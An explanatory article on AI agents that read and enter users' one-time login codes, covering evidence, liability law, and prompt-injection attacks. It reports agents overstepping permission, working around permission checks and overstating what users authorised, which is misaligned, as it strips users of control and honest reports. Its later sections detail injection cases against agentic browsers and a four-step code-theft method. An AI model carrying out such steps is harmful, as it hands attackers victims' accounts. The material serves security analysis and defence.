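Firstwork, which makes agents for office work, gives them a "Fetch OTP" instruction for websites that ask for a second factor "during login or sensitive actions". The instruction waits for a code to arrive by email or text, extracts it and passes it to the next step, where the agent types it.

Browser Use offers developers four ways to deal with two-factor websites:

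- A person or the agent logs in once, and later sessions reuse the saved cookies.
- The agent stops at the code box, and a person takes over through a live view of the browser.
- The agent reads the code from a mailbox.
- The agent computes the code from the seed.

Saved cookies are the simplest way to get past a login, but they don't help with a step-up check. For that, the developer needs one of the other three options. Browser Use recommends the seed for people who want no human involvement.

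The mailbox can belong to the agent or to a person. Developers following Nylas's documentation (2026) choose between the two at the outset. Browser Use gives each session a new email address by default, which is useful for opening accounts. For an existing account, a developer can connect the owner's Gmail or ask the owner to set up a rule that forwards the agent a copy of every email from one service. Browser Use's example is a rule for emails from a bank's no-reply address.

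Forwarding protects the owner's privacy better than a connector does, because the agent sees only the few messages forwarded to it. It also keeps the agent from reading codes from other services, which limits the damage to one account. But the forwarded messages include the ones that protect that account, so forwarding is much less help to a user worried about their bank account.

The clearest example is AWS Security Agent. AWS (2026) announced on 6 August that the agent could now test applications that email codes or links at login. Such applications were previously out of scope because the agent had no way to get the messages. AWS now generates a separate forwarding address for each set of login details, and the customer adds a rule in their existing email service to forward messages there. During a test, the agent reads each forwarded message and submits the code or link. AWS says this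 means it doesn't have to store anyone's mailbox password.

The customer in this case owns the application and has asked for the test, and AWS tells customers to use test accounts rather than personal ones. Still, the tested website emails a code and gets it back, just as in any normal login. A company that buys a tool to check its defences relies on the tool getting past an emailed code.

### Where agents get stuck

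Many runs still fail, mostly for mundane reasons. Nylas says that most emailed codes expire in 5 to 15 minutes, so an agent that switches to another task may come back too late. Firstwork warns that a code may take seconds to minutes to arrive, so the developer has to decide how long the agent should wait. The Nylas recipe stops waiting after a minute. TOTP avoids the delivery delay but leaves less time to enter the code, although an agent with the seed can compute a new code if the old one expires.

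An inbox may also contain several codes. If the agent presses "Send again" because the first email seems late, two messages can arrive, and on many websites only the newer code works. Nylas advises developers to use the newest message, and its code-fetching command ignores anything more than a few minutes old. If a message contains several numbers, the command picks the one closest to words such as "verification code" or "PIN". Banks and other large companies sometimes switch between six digits, eight digits and a mix of letters and numbers, which defeats simple searches but gives a language model little trouble.

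Websites can also block the agent. A program that keeps requesting codes looks like an attacker, and Nylas warns that the service may block its address. In the Grok Bot test that 字母榜 describes, the bot registered a ChatGPT account that stopped working within half an hour. The cause is unknown, so this is weak evidence of a block on agents. Some sites also show puzzles meant to tell people from programs. Anthropic prohibits Claude in Chrome from getting around such checks, but 字母榜 mentions an OpenAI agent that offered to solve one and did so with the user's permission.

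Better software will remove most of these obstacles, and none of them reliably protects the user. A late email or an odd format can stop an honest agent one day and not the next. The obstacles likely to last come from things the agent can't reach, such as a phone that doesn't share its texts. Giordano also lists websites that trust only one device, bank checks that require a photo of the customer, and passkeys, which may still require a person to step in. For the first two, Giordano suggests that a person log in once and let the agent reuse the saved session. The agent is then logged in, but if the bank asks for another photo before a transfer, it still needs the customer.

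## What a correct code still proves when an agent enters it

When the marketplace's server accepts the code, it has established that someone returned the right six digits in time. Whatever else the marketplace believes about the payout change is an inference. Services commonly infer four things:

- Channel control: whoever asked for the change can read the potter's mailbox.
- Involvement: the request comes from the potter, or from someone acting for her.
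- Presence: a human is there now, reading and typing.
- Consent: the potter wants her payouts to go to this particular account.

Developers rarely had to separate these four conclusions, because the potter used to support them all by opening her email, reading the message and copying the digits. But each conclusion after channel control needs an extra assumption. Involvement follows only if only the potter and people she trusts read the mailbox. Presence follows only if reading and typing require a person. Consent follows only if that person understood what the code was for and would have stopped if it had been for something else.

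One way to test an inference from a correct code is to ask whether the server would still have received the code if the inference were false. Say the potter tells her agent to change the account and then goes out. If the agent couldn't read her mailbox, the server would have received no code, so the code is good evidence of channel control. But the agent returns a correct code whether she is out or at her desk, so the code isn't evidence of presence. It isn't evidence of consent either. She did consent to this change, but the agent would also have returned a correct code if it had misread her message and entered a supplier's account number.

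A correct code entered by an agent still suggests that the user once gave someone or something access, because an agent doesn't usually get into both a session and a mailbox unless the user put it there. But the code doesn't show that the user had anything to do with the current request.

### The argument for collapse

A pessimist could go further and argue that the code is now worthless as a sign of human involvement:

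1. A code is evidence of a human only if nobody and nothing but the human can read it.
2. The agent can read it.
3. So the code is no evidence of a human.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the first premise is too strong. A wet umbrella is evidence of rain even though a garden sprinkler could have wet it. What matters is how much more often a correct code turns up with a human there than without one:

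strength of the evidence = P(correct code given a human) ÷ P(correct code given no human)

A ratio of 1 means that the code carries no information on the question.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a marketplace receives 1,000 requests to change payouts, 900 from people at their keyboards and 100 from unsupervised agents. Before any check, a request has a 90% chance of coming from a person. People enter the code correctly 95% of the time, which gives 855 correct codes. If only 20 of the agents can read the mailbox, and they succeed just as often, they add 19 correct codes. People then account for 855 of the 874 correct codes, so a correct code raises the chance that a request came from a person to 97.8%. If all 100 agents can read the mailbox, they add 95 correct codes, and people account for 855 of 950, so the chance stays at 90%.

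The same code can be strong evidence that a login came from the account holder or her agent rather than a stranger. In an earlier example, a stranger with a leaked password could read the victim's email 2% of the time. If the account holder or her agent enters the correct code 95% of the time, a correct code is about 48 times as likely when one of them is logging in as when the stranger is.

A correct code is evidence that a human is present only if an unattended agent is less likely than a human to return it. The potter's agent is about as likely to return it as she is, so a correct code entered for her account is no evidence that a human is present.

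This version works, but its second premise holds only for particular accounts at particular times. It is false for someone whose texts never leave the phone, and it becomes false for the potter when she removes the agent from her mailbox and browser. The marketplace can't see any of this, so it has to rely on an average over all its customers. For now that average is probably good. *Bankerna* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish report on American banks and AI agents, cites Forrester analyst Sucharita Kodali, who finds that most people don't know what agents are, let alone use them. The average will get worse as more people connect agents, and it is already a poor guide to the customers who have.

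### "The user gave the agent the inbox"

The potter chose to connect her mailbox, so the agent arguably uses her codes with her authority. Businesses have long let a bookkeeper open a shared mailbox and enter the bank's code, and nobody thinks the check has failed. The law generally treats what an agent does within its authority as the act of the person who appointed it. A service that required account holders to enter codes themselves would also shut out people who can't easily use a website on their own, including some disabled people who rely on software to do it.

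Permission can make an agent's use of a code proper, but it doesn't restore the lost evidence, because permission has limits and the code carries no information about them. The potter may not have thought about codes when she connected her mailbox. Even if she wanted the agent to use them, the marketplace has no way to know. Banks face the same problem with purchases. *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), from the payments news site PYMNTS, points out that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised.

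Instructions to agents also tend to be loose. Kacy Kim, a marketing professor whom Colliander cites, observes that consumers approve goals, not every click. If the potter asks her agent to "sort out why I'm being paid late", she may or may not have authorised a new payout account. A bookkeeper could misjudge that too, but the potter can often give a bookkeeper a separate login with limited rights, so the marketplace can tell who acted. When an agent uses her own session and mailbox, the marketplace can't see that she delegated the task.

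Lawyers distinguish actual authority, which is what someone permitted, from apparent authority, which is what they led the other side to believe they had permitted. The marketplace could argue that the potter led it to rely on codes sent to that mailbox by keeping the address on file. That might be a fair reason for her to bear a loss, but it isn't evidence that she wanted the change.

### "It still stops an outsider"

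When an agent enters a correct emailed code, all the code still proves is that whoever entered it has access to the email account. A criminal who has only the account holder's password or session cookie still can't pass the check, and this is the best reason for services to keep emailed codes.

A correct code protects against fewer people than it used to. A colleague who found the potter's laptop unlocked could always get the code from her email if she was still signed in. Now, even if she has signed out of webmail, the colleague can ask the agent for the code as long as its email connector is on. A remote attacker may also be able to instruct the agent through a web page or email it reads. The code still protects against outsiders who can't influence the agent, but the marketplace doesn't know how many can.

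### "People already let phones and relatives do this"

Other software transferred one-time codes long before AI agents did. An iPhone shows a texted code above the keyboard, and the user can enter it with a tap without reading the message. On Android, an app can read a text meant for it and confirm a phone number without a tap. It may seem odd to say that agents make codes useless if these features didn't.

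Autofill weakened the evidence that a person is present, and where it needs no tap, it removed manual entry altogether. But usually a person has just opened the app or website and started the action, and the software only fills in the code. An agent can both decide to request a code and enter it, so no step needs a person. Login companies have also been cautious about email. Auth0, which sells login software, explains in *OTP Email Code Autofill in the OTP Input Field* that it has no built-in feature for filling in emailed codes because security and privacy policies restrict access to a user's inbox.

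Relatives and assistants are a closer comparison. A daughter who manages her father's bank account may read his texts and enter his codes, and the bank will believe that he did it. In such cases it was already doubtful whether the account holder was involved, present or consenting, and services tolerated that. But if the daughter reads a message about a transfer she doesn't recognise, she can stop and call her father. She also has to be awake, and she probably manages only one or two accounts. An agent may stop too, but whether it does depends on its training and settings, and the same fault can affect everyone who uses it. Agents differ from relatives mostly in scale and reliability, and the older practice had some of the same weakness.

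### "A code never showed consent anyway"

Many messages contain only a number and a warning not to share it. People copy the digits from a notification without opening the email, and fake websites work because victims type codes without checking what they are for. An authenticator app is worse, since it shows the same six digits whether the user is signing in or giving away the account. On this view, a correct code was never evidence of consent, so no such evidence is lost when an agent enters it.

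A person who enters a code that arrives without a description of the action shows, at best, that they want to get past the current screen. But some messages do describe the action. If an online marketplace emails a potter "You asked to move your payouts to the account ending 6402", she has a chance to notice that 6402 isn't her account. Suppose she would notice one time in four. The check then catches a quarter of the wrong changes that reach her. If her agent reads the email instead, catching the error depends on whether the agent compares the number with what she asked for, and an agent that made the mistake may well repeat it. The potter loses a chance to refuse the change, which was worth something even if she often missed the error.

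### Four hard cases

Agents and users can also share the work of entering a code. The table shows what is true in each of four such arrangements. The marketplace can't tell them apart because it receives six correct digits each time.

| Arrangement | Who reads the code | Is a human present? | Does the user consent to this action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user reads the code out to the agent | The user | Yes | Yes, if she knows what the code is for |
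| The user permits one use of a code | The agent | Yes, at the moment of permission | Yes, if the request named the action |
| The agent has its own mailbox | The agent | Not necessarily | Only through her original instruction |
| A notification appears while the agent watches the screen | The agent, and perhaps the user | Unknown | Not through the code |

If the potter's agent has no access to her email, it may stop at the code box and ask her for the digits. She opens the message on her phone and reads them out. This keeps nearly everything the old check provided, because the agent can't continue without her. But she may misunderstand what she is approving. If the message names the new account, she has a description that didn't come from the agent. If it contains only digits, she has to rely on what the agent told her, much as the victim of a phone scam relies on the caller who claims to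 need a code "to cancel a payment".

Permission for one use is harder to judge. Suppose the agent says a code has arrived and asks to use it, and the potter clicks "Allow". She is present when she clicks, and if the request includes the account number, she has consented to the change. But she gave that permission to the agent's maker, and the marketplace isn't told. If she allowed the code in the morning for a job that runs at midnight, no one has to be present when the agent enters it. The marketplace will reject the same code a second time, but nothing on its side stops the agent from requesting and reading a new one, so the limit to one use holds only if the agent's software enforces it.

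When an agent has its own mailbox, what a code proves depends on whose account it is. If the agent opened the account with its own address, the code proves that the agent can read its own mail, which is exactly what the service asked for and may be enough for a free trial. If the potter instead puts the agent's address on file for her existing shop, the code checks the agent's access to email rather than hers. She also stops seeing the emails that would warn her of a change. As with a forwarding rule, though, the agent can't read codes for her other accounts.

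A notification can show the agent a code even if the potter has refused it access to her email and messages. Suppose she lets it see her screen so that it can fill in a spreadsheet, and a text containing the code appears in the corner. If the notification stays up for five seconds and the agent takes a screenshot every ten, it has an even chance of catching the code. If it can trigger three codes, with an independent even chance of catching each, it will catch at least one with probability 1 − (1/2)³, or seven in eight. The potter has neither delegated the code to the agent nor read it out. The marketplace can infer only that whoever asked for the change could see a screen where her messages appear, which is less than control of her phone or mailbox.

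### How banks treat agent logins

Since codes no longer settle whether a customer is present, a bank has to look for other signs, such as a familiar device or internet address, but these don't settle it either. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* explains that software using the customer's phone, internet address and login looks to the bank like the customer. Ward, who is quoted in the article, had recently built working agents in about ten minutes and doubted that his own bank would flag their activity as not his.

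Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, an investigation for the news site Axios, reports that major US banks have detected outside agents in customers' accounts. Usually the customer had given the agent permission and a login, which most banks forbid because they require people to log in themselves. Some banks also saw agents ring call centres or take steps that didn't seem to come from the customer. The report shows that agent logins happen, but it gives no counts and much of it comes from unnamed sources. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson told Mills that the bank had not seen "rogue AI agents" on its platforms.

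Banks can sometimes establish that no person is present, but the same sources told Mills that many can't tell whether a customer directed what an agent did. One executive said it was hard even to distinguish an agent that had the customer's permission from one that had got in without it.

Several banks have responded by blocking or restricting agents. Morgan Stanley has begun blocking them, according to Mills. Hong (2026), in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*, reports that JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, announced a similar block in October. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports that Citi bars outside agents from logging in or making transactions, though customers can still give certain approved services read-only access. Bank of America wants a human to approve money leaving an account, and is limiting agents while it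 works out who is liable for the payments they authorise.

If banks could block every agent, a correct code would again be evidence that a person entered it. In practice, they can block only the agents they recognise. Banks have a financial motive for blocking agents as well as a security one. According to Albu, US lenders have told regulators that agents could move idle deposits into accounts that pay more interest, which would be good for customers and expensive for banks.

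### Who bears the loss under US law

In the US, Regulation E limits what consumers can lose when someone takes money from their bank accounts electronically. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is its main enforcer for the largest banks. A customer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days generally loses no more than $50. The protection covers only unauthorised transfers, meaning those that someone else starts without actual authority and that don't benefit the customer.

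The definition has an exception that matters a great deal for agents. A transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer had "furnished" an access device to the person who made it, unless the customer had already told the bank that this person's transfers were no longer authorised. The CFPB's text defines an access device as a card, a code or any other means of access to the account, or a combination of these. The exception is also in the statute itself, as quoted in National Law Review's *Fraud Exception to Unauthorized Electronic Transfers Under the Electronic Funds Transfer Act*. A regulator can therefore interpret the exception, but only Congress can remove it.

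The official commentary on the rule, *12 C.F.R. Supplement I to Part 205*, applies the exception to a family member or co-worker who has both the device and permission to make transfers. If that person goes beyond what the customer allowed, the customer is liable for the full amount until the bank receives notice. For example, if a man gives his brother his bank card and PIN to withdraw $80 and the brother takes $800, the man bears the whole loss. If an AI agent is treated like the brother, a customer who asks it to send $80 would also bear the whole loss if it sent $800 to the wrong person.

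It isn't clear that an agent counts as a person under Regulation E, which defines a person as a human being or an organisation. Software doesn't qualify, although the company that runs it might. A bank could also argue that the agent is only a tool and that the customer made the transfer. It is also unclear what the customer has furnished. Someone who types a banking password into an agent has clearly handed over a means of access, but someone who connected a mailbox so the agent could sort orders gave it access to email, where the bank's code later arrived.

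According to the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, which a law firm has republished, a customer who is tricked into giving a criminal account information has not furnished an access device. The bank also can't hold the customer's carelessness against them. A customer who reads a code to a scammer on the phone therefore keeps the legal protection, but one who willingly gives an agent the same access may lose it. If an attacker takes control of the agent, the customer can argue that the attacker made the transfer and that the customer gave the attacker nothing.

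These rules would not help the potter. Regulation E covers transfers out of a consumer's account, but a changed payout setting diverts money before it reaches her. And the account that receives a shop's income may be a business account, which the regulation doesn't cover.

Banks have begun to state in their customer agreements who is responsible for what an AI agent does. According to Colliander, Wells Fargo's terms of 24 November treat instructions from an agent as if the customer had started and approved them, even when the agent exceeds what the customer told it to do. The customer must withdraw the agent's access in time, keep proof and show it on request. That seems to demand more than Regulation E, which only requires the customer to tell the bank. JPMorgan's terms of 27 October make a customer who gives an outside AI access responsible for all risks and losses. Citi treats everything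 an outside agent does as the customer's own act, even if someone hacks the agent, according to 송 (2026), in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*. Bank of America took the softer step of emailing customers that, if they share a login, "you're responsible for activity resulting from that access", as quoted by Keverenge (2026) in *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords*.

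A bank can't remove a customer's legal rights by contract, and Colliander notes that the Wells Fargo and JPMorgan terms apply only as far as the law allows. As of late November, no US regulator or court had decided whether an AI agent falls under the exception for furnished access, but that may change soon. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported on 8 December that the state was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting these losses onto customers. Lawyers who spoke to the legal news service Law360 for *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect lawsuits.

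### The European duty to protect credentials

Article 69 of the EU's second Payment Services Directive, the 2015 law behind the two-factor rule for payments, requires customers to take all reasonable steps to keep their security credentials safe. Under Article 74, a customer usually has to cover at most €50 of an unauthorised payment, but must cover all of it if they broke that duty on purpose or through gross negligence. The directive's preamble describes gross negligence as a significant degree of carelessness, such as keeping the credentials next to the card where other people can easily read them.

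The directive predates AI agents, and how this test applies to them is an open question. Pasting a banking password and an authenticator seed into an agent's instructions looks fairly close to the example in the preamble. Connecting a mailbox to a well-known company's assistant for an ordinary purpose looks much less careless, even if a bank later sends a code there. Also according to the preamble, banks shouldn't word their security terms in a way that stops customers from using other licensed payment services, including those that start payments on a customer's behalf. An agent whose maker has no such licence can't rely on that.

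If a customer denies authorising a payment, Article 72 of the directive requires the bank to show that the payment was authenticated and that no technical fault affected it. Even then, a record that someone used the customer's credentials is not necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment or was grossly negligent, so a bank whose only evidence is a correctly entered code may have to refund the money.

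## What goes wrong when an agent supplies the code

Disputes over who pays usually begin with an action the customer didn't want. An agent that can read the customer's codes may complete one because it misunderstood the task, fetched a code nobody had told it to use, or was taken over by an attacker. A person at the code prompt might have caught any of these problems, each from a different clue.

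### When the agent misunderstands the task

Suppose the potter moves to a new studio and asks her agent to update her marketplace details from a letter in her files. The letter gives the new address, but also the number of a bank account she has since closed. The agent changes both. The marketplace accepts the address and emails a code to confirm the bank account.

If the potter had to enter that code herself, she would probably wonder why a change of address needed one. She might catch the mistake without reading the message, because the marketplace sends codes only for sensitive changes and she hadn't asked for a sensitive change.

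The agent has no reason to be surprised by the code, because it has already decided to change the account and websites normally send a code at that point. Even if it compares the account number in the email with the one in the letter, the two will match, because the wrong number came from the letter.

When an agent enters a user's codes, she loses more protection if the service rarely asks for them. Someone who gets one code a month will probably stop and look at it, while someone who enters ten a day may type in the next one without thinking.

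### When the agent fetches a code nobody told it to use

Suppose she asks the agent what she earned in March, and the marketplace requires a code before it will show her tax documents. The agent could stop and tell her, or it could get the code from her mailbox, which she connected so that it could sort her orders, and continue. If it continues, she gets her figure, and she might well have agreed to that. But the agent never asked her, and another time the code may protect something she would have refused to allow.

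It is hard to say exactly where the user's permission ends. A request to change the payout account arguably covers entering the code, since the change can't go through without it, but a request to look up a number covers it much less clearly. Training that rewards finished tasks can also reward getting past obstacles, so an agent may end up treating a code box much like a cookie banner.

AI companies have seen this kind of behaviour in their own tests. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model pushed ahead without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Anthropic's September system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model sometimes worked around broken permission checks to finish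 a task, including by overstating what the user had authorised.

OpenAI's other reason was honesty. Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model also fell short in "how it communicates back to the user" about its work. This matters for codes because the user often learns what happened only from the agent's summary. If the summary doesn't mention the code, the potter can learn about it only from an email she may never open.

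A code that arrives out of the agent's reach prevents this failure almost completely, because the agent has to stop and ask for it.

### When an attacker takes control

Prompt injection is an attack that makes an agent work for someone other than its user, unlike an error in which the agent misreads or oversteps the user's request. A language model receives the user's request and the text of a web page as parts of one input, and it may follow a sentence on the page that is worded as an instruction. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) defines prompt injection as an attack that becomes possible when an agent misinterprets data as additional instructions.

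The attacker can put the text in a comment, an email, a calendar invitation, an advertisement or a shared document. The attacker needs no password and no flaw in the browser's code. The victim only has to ask the agent to do something ordinary that involves reading the text, such as summarizing the page. If the injection works, the hijacked agent follows the attacker's instructions with the user's access.

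Security researchers call this indirect injection. In a direct injection, the user tries to override the model's rules. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports separate results for the two, with indirect injection succeeding far more often.

A person entering the code themselves would have a good chance of noticing a hijacking. If they asked for a summary of a web page and then received a login code for an unrelated service, they would have reason to be suspicious, even without knowing what had happened.

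### What the inbox adds

A hijacked agent can do damage on websites where its user is signed in. If it can also read the user's email, it can help an attacker get into websites where the user isn't signed in.

Suppose the potter's browser has open sessions with four websites, and she has registered sixty accounts with her email address. If forty of those accounts accept an emailed code for a login or password reset, the attacker can reach at least forty accounts instead of four. These figures are invented, but Jin and colleagues found that email is a very common route into accounts.

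Collecting a code takes four steps:

1. The attacker enters the victim's email address on a service's login or "forgot password" page, or has the agent do it.
2. The service emails a code or a link.
3. The hijacked agent reads it and sends it to the attacker, for example by posting it in a public comment.
4. The attacker enters it on another computer, and the service starts a session there.

After step 4, the attacker no longer needs the agent. The attacker's session continues even if the victim closes the browser or disconnects the mailbox. The agent's safety training no longer limits the attacker either. Even if the agent would refuse to empty a bank account, the attack only requires it to copy out a short number, and the attacker can do the rest by hand.

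The attack fails if the agent can't send anything out, or if the service requires something that isn't in the mailbox.

### Accounts that researchers opened with emailed codes

Brave, which makes a web browser with its own AI assistant, found a working example in July 2025 in a competitor's product. This was Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity in which an agent can act for the user. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, describe a test on a Reddit page where one comment contained hidden instructions. The user opened the page and clicked a button to summarise it. The agent then did the following:

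- It looked up the user's email address in their Perplexity account.
- It asked Perplexity for a login code.
- It read the code in Gmail, where the user was already signed in.
- It posted the address and the code as a reply to the comment.

The user did nothing after the first click. Perplexity let people log in with an email address and a code, so the code was the only secret the attacker needed. The agent could already use the Perplexity account in the victim's own browser, and the code let the attacker open the same account anywhere else.

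A later attack reached three accounts from a single email. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome*, from August 2026, describes the attack on Anthropic's browser extension of that name. Zenity sells security for AI agents. In the demonstration, the victim asked Claude to summarise some recent emails, including a friendly invitation to coffee with hidden instructions. Claude produced the summary as usual while a program supplied by the researchers ran in the victim's browser, monitored the inbox and passed on the codes that arrived.

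| Account | What the researchers requested | What arrived in the inbox | What they reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | A sign-in, from their own server | A confirmation code | The user's messages and identity at work |
| X | A password reset | A confirmation code | A signed-in session |
| Claude.ai | A login link | The link | Past chats, uploaded files and connectors |

The researchers didn't need the victim to be signed in to Slack or X at the time. Each service accepted mailbox access as proof of identity, and the researchers had that access once Claude read the email.

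The Claude.ai account was probably the most valuable of the three, because it came with the connectors the user had set up. If one of them was for Gmail, an attacker could presumably keep reading codes through it after the victim closed the browser.

In this attack, a program picked out the codes without the language model having to read them, so hiding the codes from the model would not have helped.

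Zenity Labs also used the hijacked agent to share every file in the victim's Google Drive with an outside account. That account would keep its access even after the victim changed their password and reset two-factor authentication, because Google would treat it as invited by the owner.

### A password vault that was already open

A code also gives no protection if the website never asks for one. In September 2025, Perplexity and 1Password announced that Comet would work with 1Password's browser extension. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes a test in which a user asked Comet to deal with a calendar invitation that contained an attacker's instructions. The agent went to the web version of the user's vault, where the extension signed it in automatically. It opened an entry, revealed the password and sent it to the researchers along with the username.

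In a second version, the agent changed the password of the 1Password account itself. It also copied out the Secret Key, a long string that 1Password requires along with the password on any new device. An attacker with both could take over the whole account.

The agent could read the entry without a code because the vault was already unlocked. In the researchers' setup, the extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default. If the user had turned on multi-factor authentication for 1Password, the attacker could not have logged in with the new password, so the full takeover would have failed. But Zenity Labs note that the agent could still have read entries in the unlocked vault and sent them out.

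This is worse for people who keep authenticator seeds or recovery codes in the vault, because the thief can get those too.

### Information that crosses between websites

In late January and early February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington tested how AI agents in seven browsers affected the same-origin policy. This policy prevents one website from reading or changing another in the same browser, so a malicious page in one tab can't read the webmail in the next. An agent that can see both tabs may carry information between them.

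A test page had a form and a frame showing content from another website. When the user asked for a summary, instructions on the page told the agent to include the framed content and enter the summary in the form, which then sent it to the attacker.

The researchers stole data this way from ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, in its agent mode. Comet, Claude in Chrome, and Chrome with Gemini gave their agents enough access for a similar attack to work if an injection succeeded. Brave's Leo, Microsoft's Edge with Copilot, and Firefox's AI mode restricted their agents more, and those agents could also do less for the user.

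The test did not involve one-time codes, but the University of Washington's summary compares the attack to an advertisement on an email site that copies information from the user's emails. Those emails could include codes. In current browsers, the attack works only if the sensitive website allows other sites to embed it and has loose enough cookie settings. The reverse arrangement, where a malicious frame reads the page around it, doesn't need the sensitive site to be embedded.

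Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that in several of these browsers the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. They also found that some agents mixed information from different websites in long-term memory. An instruction that fails at first might therefore work later, once the agent has stored it without clearly recording its source.

Gifts from Microsoft partly funded the study, and Microsoft's browser was among those with stronger security. The researchers have published their test pages, so others can check the result.

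### What the companies did

Perplexity acknowledged Brave's report within two days, on 27 July 2025, and made a first fix, which Brave found incomplete the next day. A test on 13 August suggested that the flaw was gone, and Brave published its findings a week later, but further testing showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully prevented this kind of attack. According to Particle News, Perplexity maintains that it fixed the flaw and knows of no compromised data. Brave's retest is better evidence of whether the flaw was fixed, though Brave competes with Perplexity.

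Zenity Labs reported the vault attack to Perplexity and 1Password on 3 November 2025. Perplexity improved its detection of injections, made the agent ask for confirmation more often before sensitive actions, and let users block it from chosen websites. 1Password added one setting that turns off automatic sign-in to the web vault and another that requires the user's confirmation before the extension fills in a password. Zenity Labs says the attack would not have been possible with both settings on. But 1Password left automatic sign-in and the long unlock period as the defaults, so users who don't change these defaults remain exposed.

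The Claude in Chrome reports had a less satisfactory outcome. Zenity Labs sent the first on 27 December 2025 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. On 27 January 2026, its status became "Informative", a label for reports that contain useful information but don't call for a fix. Zenity Labs sent the second report, which described the account takeovers, on 12 January. HackerOne closed it the next day as a duplicate of the first, and Anthropic later said it was not eligible for its disclosure programme. Zenity Labs wrote in August that the vulnerabilities "persist to this day".

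A company could reasonably treat prompt injection as a known weakness of all such agents and work on it through training, rather than handle each example as a separate bug. That might explain the label, but it doesn't tell users when they can consider this attack fixed.

Responses to the University of Washington study also varied. Brave, Google and Microsoft engaged with the findings, and Anthropic did not reply. OpenAI declined the report because the researchers had not shown a full attack, including the injection. The project page lists Firefox as both declining and not replying. The university's summary, which is probably right, lists Perplexity as declining and Firefox as not replying.

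OpenAI's objection has some merit. If a model never followed injected instructions, an attacker would gain nothing from its wide access. The practical risk therefore depends heavily on how often injections succeed.

### How often injections succeed now

Testers measure this by planting instructions in web pages, emails or files and counting how often the model follows them. The Decoder reports the results Anthropic published for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, including a test by the security firm Gray Swan. TechRepublic reports OpenAI's figures for the three versions of GPT-5.6, from an update on 3 August.

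| Test | Conditions | Model | Success rate for attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, browser use | 129 scenarios | Claude Opus 5 | 0% |
| Gray Swan, general indirect injection | After 15 attempts | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Gray Swan, general indirect injection | After 15 attempts | Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Gray Swan, general indirect injection | After 15 attempts | Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Gray Swan, general indirect injection | After 15 attempts | Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
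| OpenAI, indirect injection | Average across its test environments | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% |
| OpenAI, indirect injection | Average across its test environments | GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% |
| OpenAI, indirect injection | Average across its test environments | GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% |

Both companies have released newer models since. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, from September, as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol.

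The Anthropic and OpenAI rows don't show which company's models are safer, because the attacks, the settings and the number of attempts differ. In May, VentureBeat compared the companies' published tests. Anthropic had tested four kinds of use, including browsers, while OpenAI had tested only connectors, using known attacks. Google had published no injection test for Gemini 3, and Meta had used a set of 97 tasks.

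The number of attempts matters because an attacker can send more than one email. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for an older Claude model. One very strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time, and a hundred succeeded 63% of the time. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the formula would be

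P(at least one success in n attempts) = 1 − (1 − 0.047)^n

The formula gives about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured figures are lower, especially for a hundred attempts, probably because some attacks almost always fail while others succeed easily. Repeating a failed attack therefore helps less than the formula predicts, but repetition still raised a small chance of success to more than 50%.

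Safeguards outside the model can also make prompt injections less likely to succeed. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* reports that an attacker with 100 attempts in each test environment had a success rate of 8.0% against Opus 4.5 alone, and 1.4% once Anthropic added its improved safeguards. The post still called prompt injection "far from a solved problem".

The zero for Opus 5 is a large improvement, but it doesn't prove that the model is immune. If the true success rate were 2.3%, 129 independent scenarios would still produce no successes about one time in twenty. Real attackers also keep changing an attack until it works, rather than drawing one at random from a laboratory's collection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns of the company's alignment tests that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across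 settings".

Anthropic's result of zero also doesn't show whether the Zenity attack still works. Anthropic tested a particular model in its own scenarios, while Zenity Labs attacked the extension as a whole. The newer models may well resist Zenity's email, but only a retest of the same attack on the current extension would show whether they do.

### From a demonstration to ordinary use

A demonstration can prove that an attack is possible and show what it reaches. It can't show how often the attack happens, because the researchers choose the product, set up the victim's accounts and make sure that the agent reads the malicious text. In ordinary use, each of these has its own probability. A rough estimate would be

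accounts taken over = users × share whose agent reads a malicious text × share of those injections that succeed × accounts opened per hijacking

Laboratory tests measure the third term only for the attacks they include. The Zenity attack shows that the fourth term can be at least three. Neither the tests nor the attack provides evidence about the second term.

Suppose a million people let an agent read their email and browse, injections succeed 2% of the time, and each success opens five accounts. If one user in a thousand encounters a malicious text in a year, attackers take over 100 accounts. If one in ten does, they take over 10,000. These figures are invented, but the total depends heavily on how often users encounter malicious text, which the demonstrations don't measure.

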